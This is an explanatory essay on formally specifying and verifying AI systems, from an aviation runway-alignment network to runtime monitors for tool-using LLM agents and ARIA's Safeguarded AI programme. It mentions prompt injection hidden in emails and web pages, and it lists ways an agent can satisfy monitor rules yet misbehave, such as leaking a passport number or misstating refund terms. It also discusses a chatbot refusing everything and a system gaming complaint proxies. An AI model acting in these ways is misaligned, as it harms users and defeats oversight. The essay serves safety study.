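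Paul and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. A separate neural network for each camera estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A conventional flight management system compares the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Paul and colleagues assign the system to design assurance level (DAL) A, the strictest level, because a failure could be catastrophic.

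The network is an existing one that other researchers trained on images from a flight simulator. They reduced each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels because they wanted to analyse the network with Marabou. Paul and colleagues don't report any proofs about it. Their evidence about its behaviour is its average squared error on 26,396 test images, with position and angle combined into one number:

| Conditions | Error |
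|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 |
| Morning | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 |
| Night | 15.7 |

Models trained only on morning, afternoon or overcast images had much larger errors at night, from 69 to 103. Training on all four conditions reduced the night error, but it was still four to six times as large as the daytime error. An average error also doesn't show how often the network would steer an aircraft off the runway.

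All the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, but the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing. Before anyone could use these data to support a claim about the real system, they would have to show that the network also works on images from the other two positions.

The example requirements given by Paul and colleagues are hard to use as formal properties. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway when it receives an image that has passed a filter. Without a permitted error, this requirement is either impossible to meet exactly or too vague to test. Another requires the training data to include all known variations that can affect the output, except deliberate attacks. This requirement applies to the data, so a network can still make dangerous mistakes even if its developers meet it. Paul and colleagues call it notional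 and do not assess its quality.

The requirement closest to a temporal logic formula is that the conventional flight management system must announce a failure if the results from all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. Engineers would still need to define "disagree", including the tolerance and whether one outlier is enough. The rule may also miss shared errors, which three networks trained on the same data could easily make. For example, if the true angle is 0° and the networks output 0°, 5° and 5.1°, the two wrong answers agree with each other.

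### Why innocuity is the hardest to show

In conventional software, engineers can look for code that no requirement explains. A neural network has no parts that engineers can check this way, so Paul and colleagues instead have them list every way the learned component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome. For each failure, engineers add a requirement that prevents it or limits its effects. The requirement can apply to the component itself or to a later part of the system, such as the flight management system.

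This treats some ordinary mistakes as failures. Developers expect a network to be wrong occasionally on new images, but a wrong angle goes on the list of failures if it could lead to incorrect steering.

Paul and colleagues conclude that if engineers have dealt with every identified failure, no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. This follows only if the list of identified failures is complete. They acknowledge in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments, so the argument for innocuity depends on the people who compile and review the list.

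The requirements have been translated into SADL, a formal language for describing how requirements, hazards and components are related. A tool can use this description to assemble a safety argument once evidence is available. This helps reviewers find missing links, but the description is not a specification that a network verifier could check.

They also require separate data for developing and approving the network. Engineers should evaluate the network twice on the approval data, once after training and once on the target hardware or a suitable substitute. The second evaluation can reveal differences caused by arithmetic or file conversion, but only on the inputs engineers test. The approach doesn't prescribe a particular kind of evidence, so engineers could add proofs of stability.

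### The aviation standard and the ISO standard

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft, which covers only supervised learning and networks that don't change after deployment. Developers can't use it for components above DAL C, so it excludes the hypothetical runway system and any other system whose failure could be catastrophic.

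Under the draft, developers set requirements for performance, data quality and the development process, with stricter objectives for more serious hazards. The committee calls its approach performance-based and equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. This approach suits statistical tests better than properties that must hold for every input. The committee's overview doesn't mention a requirement for formal proof.

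The first SAE ballot on the draft produced about 1,800 comments. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026, but warned that the schedule could change. *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, the abstract of Kirov's keynote for a 2026 conference, still describes the standard as being developed. EUROCAE has scheduled a supporting document for June 2027.

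ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks, but it isn't an aviation standard. A company that follows it still has to choose the inputs and the size of the changes to them, and may find that its network isn't robust.

The two efforts share some participants. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, MLEAP, included Numalis, a French company that sells formal analysis of AI systems. According to EASA's project slides, Numalis is an editor of ISO/IEC standards on AI robustness. The project studied how representative data are, how well networks generalise and how robust they are. EASA plans to use the findings when it writes rules.

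### Where proof can replace testing

The properties that have worked best in these cases concern quantities with units, such as vibration, distance and heading. Stability is useful because engineers can specify it without knowing the correct output. Monotonicity adds knowledge about the physical world. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) study monotonicity for a network that estimates braking distance and consider it extremely important for safety there. For example, a heavier aircraft should never get a shorter estimate if everything else is the same. If-then rules come closest to specifying the task itself, but they require experts who know what the output should be.

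Cofer suggests starting with two kinds of component. For a component whose failure would have only minor effects, developers could treat the network as a black box and test it against its requirements. For a component with a few numerical inputs of known range, developers could aim for approval even at DAL A, but they would have to justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour, using formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense data. The draft standard is more cautious and limits even simple networks to DAL C.

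Testing can replace proof when developers can test every case, as with a function of a single byte. This is possible for a network with two coarsely rounded inputs, but it soon becomes impractical with more inputs.

Cofer expects that complex image-processing networks can't yet meet the objectives for the highest levels. The runway network has only 128 input pixels, so a verifier might prove that it is stable around each of the test images. People would still have to judge whether those images represent the runways, cameras and weather that the aircraft will encounter.

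## Specifying acceptable behaviour for general-purpose AI

Whoever writes a specification for a large language model doesn't know its tasks in advance. The same model may translate a letter, explain a diagnosis and rewrite a program. Its input and output can be almost any text, and the right output depends on what each user wants at that moment. By contrast, a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing has one task, and engineers know what its inputs and output mean.

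Many companies now use language models as *agents*, which carry out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that look up a reservation, send an email or pay a refund. This adds risk because the calls have real effects and the agent reads text written by strangers. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), attackers can hide commands in the emails and web pages an agent reads, causing it to make a series of calls that is harmful even though each call looks ordinary by itself. But tools also make part of the specification easier to write. Every call has a name, arguments and a result, so a formula can refer to it as directly as to a distance or a heading.

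### Rules with an exact meaning

A *trace* is the record of an agent's tool calls in order, with their arguments and results. Several kinds of requirement are exact statements about a trace or an output:

- *Format:* the answer is a valid date.
- *Permitted calls:* the agent never deletes an account and never refunds more than $200.
- *Order:* the agent checks a reservation before cancelling it.
- *Data flow:* the amount of a refund comes from the reservation system.
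- *Follow-up:* after writing a file, the agent reads it back.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, write rules like these for an airline's customer service agent. With shortened names, their rule for cancellations is:

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true

Before every cancellation c, there must be a check c′ of the same reservation confirming that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights. The sign ≺ means "comes before". A rule that applies to only one call at a time can't express this requirement.

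Another of their rules requires the refund amount to depend on data from a lookup of the same reservation. This stops the agent from inventing a number, but a refund of ten times the fare would also satisfy the rule. The cancellation rule has a gap too, because it accepts a check from the start of a long conversation even if the flight has left since. Both gaps are easy to close once somebody notices them.

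### One rule for a travel agent

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use a short company manual for booking business trips. It requires the agent to check the distance before any booking. It also forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. In temporal logic, the first rule is

¬booked(x, y) W checked(x, y)

where booked(x, y) stands for a call that books a train or flight from x to y. W means "weak until": the agent makes no booking until it has checked the distance, and never makes one if it never checks. In the paper's example, an agent that has to get someone from Toronto to Chicago tries to book twice before checking, and a monitor blocks both calls.

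An agent that does nothing satisfies this rule. The rule about flights is

G(short(x, y) → G ¬flight(x, y))

so once a check has returned a distance below 500 km, the agent never books a flight on that route. Alone, this formula permits an agent to book the flight first and check the distance afterwards. The two formulas together exclude that, but the agent can still check the distance and then stop. A third formula, F booked_ok(x, y), therefore requires a successful booking eventually.

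An agent, unlike a braking system, finishes its work, and it does so with a final call named "done". "Eventually" therefore means "before the end" here, and the monitor can reject "done" until the booking has succeeded or the agent has reached a limit on the number of calls.

An agent can satisfy all three formulas and still do any of the following:

- book the wrong date, or put the ticket in someone else's name
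- book the same trip five times
- choose a $900 economy seat when a $300 one is available
- tell the traveller that the ticket is refundable when it isn't
- use another tool to send the traveller's passport number to a stranger
- book a trip to a meeting that the host has called off

Further formulas, such as a limit of one successful booking per route and date, could exclude several of these. The false statement about refunds is harder to exclude, because MENTOR checks tool calls and not what the agent writes to people. The list is probably incomplete.

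Even the exact rules depend partly on a language model. If the distance tool returns a sentence instead of a number, a second model, called the labeler, determines whether the sentence means "less than 500 km". The monitor then applies the formula correctly to the labeler's output, so the reliability of the check depends partly on the labeler's accuracy.

### How well agents work under such rules

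Soteria has the agent write a plan before it calls any tool. The verifier Dafny checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. He et al. tested this with four language models on 207 tasks from an airline, a shop, and work with files and documents. No run broke a rule, while the other methods they tried avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks.

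The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used for scoring. It shows that the monitor works, and leaves open whether the formulas are right. The number of tasks that the agents finished is more informative. For Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the results were:

| Tasks | Finished without any checks, violations included | Finished without a violation, best other method | Finished without a violation, Soteria |
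|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

On the first two sets, the agent did much better when it had a plan to return to after a blocked call. On the third, it finished fewer tasks than the unchecked agent, though the unchecked agent broke rules in well over half of the tasks it finished.

The monitor contributed more to conformance than the advance proof. In a separate test on the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with plans checked by Dafny. Violations remained because an agent can depart from a verified plan, and only the monitor brought the number to zero. But a monitor that only blocks calls can't enforce a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria handles this rule by checking that every successful path through the plan includes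 the read.

The three sets of tasks needed 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A language model drafted the formulas and people checked them, which took a few hours per set. Some errors survived this check, and He and colleagues corrected formulas that encoded the policy wrongly and added missing ones while auditing the results. They formalised only rules that can be stated in terms of a trace of tool calls, so a policy clause about how to speak to customers would have no formula.

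Anand and colleagues used a stricter score, the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly five times out of five. MENTOR raised this score for GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on shop tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rise on shop tasks, from 23% to 26%, was within the margin of error. The team left one existing benchmark out of their main results because its scoring program, which served as the specification of correct behaviour, ignored the arguments of tool calls and so accepted some incorrect runs.

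### Harm, honesty and helpfulness

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks how one might formalise the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. "Take two of these tablets" may help one reader and injure another who has kidney disease. A formula about the text alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the specification needs a detailed model of the world outside the conversation.

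A specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. The verifier would then not need to predict the outcome of the advice, but it would have to extract beliefs from a neural network, which nobody can do reliably. Specifying honesty raises the same problem, because distinguishing a lie from a mistake requires knowing what the speaker believes.

"Harm" is also vague. People disagree about whether blunt but accurate criticism harms its recipient, and more data wouldn't settle the disagreement. "Pedestrian" has no formal definition either, but people usually agree on whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

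Engineers often replace a vague term with a measurable *proxy*. For harmful advice, this might be the number of users who complain. The proxy may track harm closely as long as nobody tries to influence it. But a system that searches for ways to reduce complaints may end up talking users out of complaining. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate to remain reliable, and more accurate still for a system that is good at planning.

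Helpfulness is also hard to specify because refusing is often the easiest way to satisfy every other rule. A chatbot that never answers gives no harmful advice and tells no lies. The requirement "the car eventually arrives" excludes a car that stays safe by never moving, but no formula that simple excludes this chatbot.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues propose handling such requirements with three components. The 17 authors include Wing, Seshia and Barrett, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

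- The *world model* predicts what happens in the world after each output of the AI.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The *verifier* checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and returns a guarantee with a number attached.

In the older notation E, M ⊨ P, E is the world model, M is the AI system and P is the specification. The main novelty is that E has to cover all future effects that matter for safety.

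Formally, the AI is a policy π that chooses actions. For each state and action, the world model m gives a *set* of probability distributions over what comes next. The set represents uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. For example, the model may include several ways a person could react without giving a probability for each, and the verifier must check them all. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m). The system passes if this number falls within a permitted range, such as a probability of harm below one in a million.

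Each component can be more or less rigorous. The paper grades them on three separate scales, so a 4 in one column isn't equivalent to a 4 in another:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No number |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
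| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models from scientists | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | Standard tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomised details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formulas whose basic terms neural networks have learned | Automated search for failures, from outside |
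| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that an AI assembles from parts people have audited | The same, using the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
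| 8 | | | The same, with known coverage after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The paper treats only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale as strong enough. Soteria's airline rules would be at level 3 of the specification scale, and MENTOR's labeler moves its rules towards level 4.

The proposal's examples range from modest to extremely ambitious. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't produce certain pathogens. This needs little more than a list of those pathogens and a reliable way to compare sequences with it. Another is a system that rejects every sequence that could be used to make anything harmful to human health. This requires a model of how molecular structure leads to disease, including for sequences nobody has seen before.

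Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace such models. It takes about three million trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million, which supports their argument. But the same calculation applies to the world model. They point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 99% after ten steps and only 37% after a thousand. If engineers estimate ε by comparing predictions with observations, they again need about three million correct predictions to show that ε is below one in a million, made under the conditions in which the AI will work.

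### Two ways to define harm

An appendix to the paper offers a definition of harm based on causal models, which show how an outcome would change if an event had been different. Every outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and the model includes a *default utility*, the level that counts as normal in the situation. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
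2. Some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose full recovery from an illness has utility 1, lasting damage 0.4 and death 0, and the default utility is 0.8. A patient who would have recovered without help follows a chatbot's advice and suffers lasting damage. The advice caused harm because the outcome's utility is below the default and the patient would have done better without the advice.

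A second patient would have died without help. The chatbot's advice saves this patient's life but leaves lasting damage, and slightly better advice would have led to full recovery. If the model includes the better advice as an alternative, the definition counts this as harm too. If the default is lowered to 0.3, the definition no longer counts this case as harm, but it no longer counts the first case as harm either. The result therefore depends on the default and the list of alternatives, both of which people have to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and acknowledge that it would be very hard to use in a complex world model.

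The other approach compares the AI with doing nothing. It appears in the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which gives as an example of a specification a limit on how likely harm may be, measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing. One way to write this is

P(harm | the AI acts) − P(harm | the AI does nothing) ≤ δ

If "harm" means the patient's death, the advice that saved the second patient easily passes. This version needs no default utility, but it still needs a list of outcomes that count as harmful. It also becomes very permissive when doing nothing is dangerous. If an electricity grid would fail with 90% probability without a controller, a controller under which it fails with 89% probability passes for any δ. If a controller is already running, somebody must also decide whether "doing nothing" means switching it off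 or leaving its last settings in place. Small permitted risks also add up, so if δ is one in a million per action, a million independent actions could together have a 63% chance of causing harm.

Researchers have also tried to infer people's goals from their behaviour, in the form of a *reward function* that scores outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantity, fit several reward functions equally well. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of lifts. Another option is a rule that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This is easier to define than harm, but it excludes most of what people want from an agent.

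### An objection that AI progress has weakened

Proof used to require a great deal of expert work. The 2024 paper acknowledged that strong guarantees were very laborious to obtain, even for simple properties of ordinary software, and relied on AI to automate much of the work. Critics doubted that AI would help enough, or soon enough.

AI has helped sooner than even the proposal's supporters expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. Ammann's thesis cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That test didn't involve proofs, but AI agents did both the programming and the proofs in Philipp's FrodoKEM project.

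Faster proof doesn't answer the objections about what to prove, or about which model of the world to prove it in.

### Objections about the physical world

Andrew Dickson raised several of these criticisms in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, quotes and answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson mainly argues that a proof applies to a simplified model and not to the world. For example, engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software had no internal faults of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson adds that predicting the physical world also requires detailed data about its present state, which nobody has.

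Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the true temperature is always below 50, the model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps more. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting state and can leave out detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. Nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, but Ammann suggests that a monitor could detect when reality departs from the simulation and switch to a backup controller.

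This answers the demand for exactness, but leaves open whether a sound model can be tight enough to prove anything. For example, "below 50 degrees" is enough to show that equipment is safe if it fails at 60, but not if it fails at 40. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and adds that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The objection to monitoring is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that the monitor checks, but the objection about feasibility is harder to dismiss.

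Its force depends on what is being modelled. A model of traffic can let pedestrians walk in any direction at up to a certain speed, and a cautious car can still get through. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI doesn't exploit it. A sound model of readers would have to allow for every way a person might react to a sentence. Since somebody could react badly to almost anything, a verifier using this model would approve an AI only if it said nothing.

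Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI is most dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and they argue that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge of the world might also exist only inside a network that people can't inspect. Their stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

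Dickson also accuses the proposal's supporters of promising a 0% failure rate. As Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment, this is unfair to the paper because the specification may itself contain a probability of harm. Ammann adds that a proof can show that an event has a probability of at most, say, 1% without ruling it out.

Another objection is that guarantees will cover only short periods. Ammann accepts that how long they can last is an open question, but argues that short guarantees can be enough if a simple backup controller is available. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. This approach suits a power plant or a drone but not advice, because a backup controller can't make a person forget what they have read.

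*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn their own world models and keep measuring their reliability. In one example, a warehouse delivery robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and hasn't encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has more data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, and parts of it still lack practical algorithms.

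Defining harm is a separate problem that even a perfect simulator wouldn't solve. It could predict that a new policy will make one group richer and another lonelier, but it couldn't determine whether that counts as harm. AI can help by proposing definitions and finding cases that two of them classify differently, but people would still have to decide those cases.

### What ARIA changed

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, and its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that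 verifies its outputs first.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have funded specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained that general models would probably soon have most of the required abilities anyway, and that he had expected to select no team. The agency moved the £18 million to the programme's tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs.

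Ammann, now the programme's director, reports a second change in the thesis of May 2026. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall handles messages with a defined format, so its specification doesn't need a definition of harm. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that verified components, including seL4, could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, one of them a helicopter.

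Ammann also writes in the new thesis that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so errors are likely to remain there. People still have to review both, so the programme funds tools that help them find hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. Ammann lists how much AI can contribute to this work as an open question, since that depends on whether the AI systems are reliable and aligned with their users.

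The thesis takes up another of Dickson's concerns, that a proof doesn't show which machine it describes. Someone who receives a verified component needs good reason to believe that the proof is about that component. Ammann treats this problem as unsolved at the programme's intended scale.

### Who chooses the acceptable risk

A verifier can show that the probability of harm is below one in a million, but it cannot show whether that is low enough. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, the specification must encode society's risk criteria, which people would ideally set through collective deliberation. These criteria could be a curve showing how many accidents of each size are acceptable per year.

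They see this as an advantage over present practice, because outsiders can read and dispute a written specification. That is realistic for two dozen rules about airline tickets, but a formal definition of harm for a general assistant might be so long and technical that few of the people it affects could judge it.

ARIA has funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to work on these questions. One question is how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose half the population would accept a one in 1,000 chance of some accident and the other half only one in a million. The ordinary average of the two limits is about one in 2,000. The geometric mean, which differs from each limit by the same factor, is about one in 32,000. If everyone must agree, the limit is one in a million, 500 times stricter than the ordinary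 average.

The people who benefit from a system may also differ from those who bear its risks. In the airline tests, the rules came from the airline's policy, so proving that a system follows them protects passengers only as much as the policy does.
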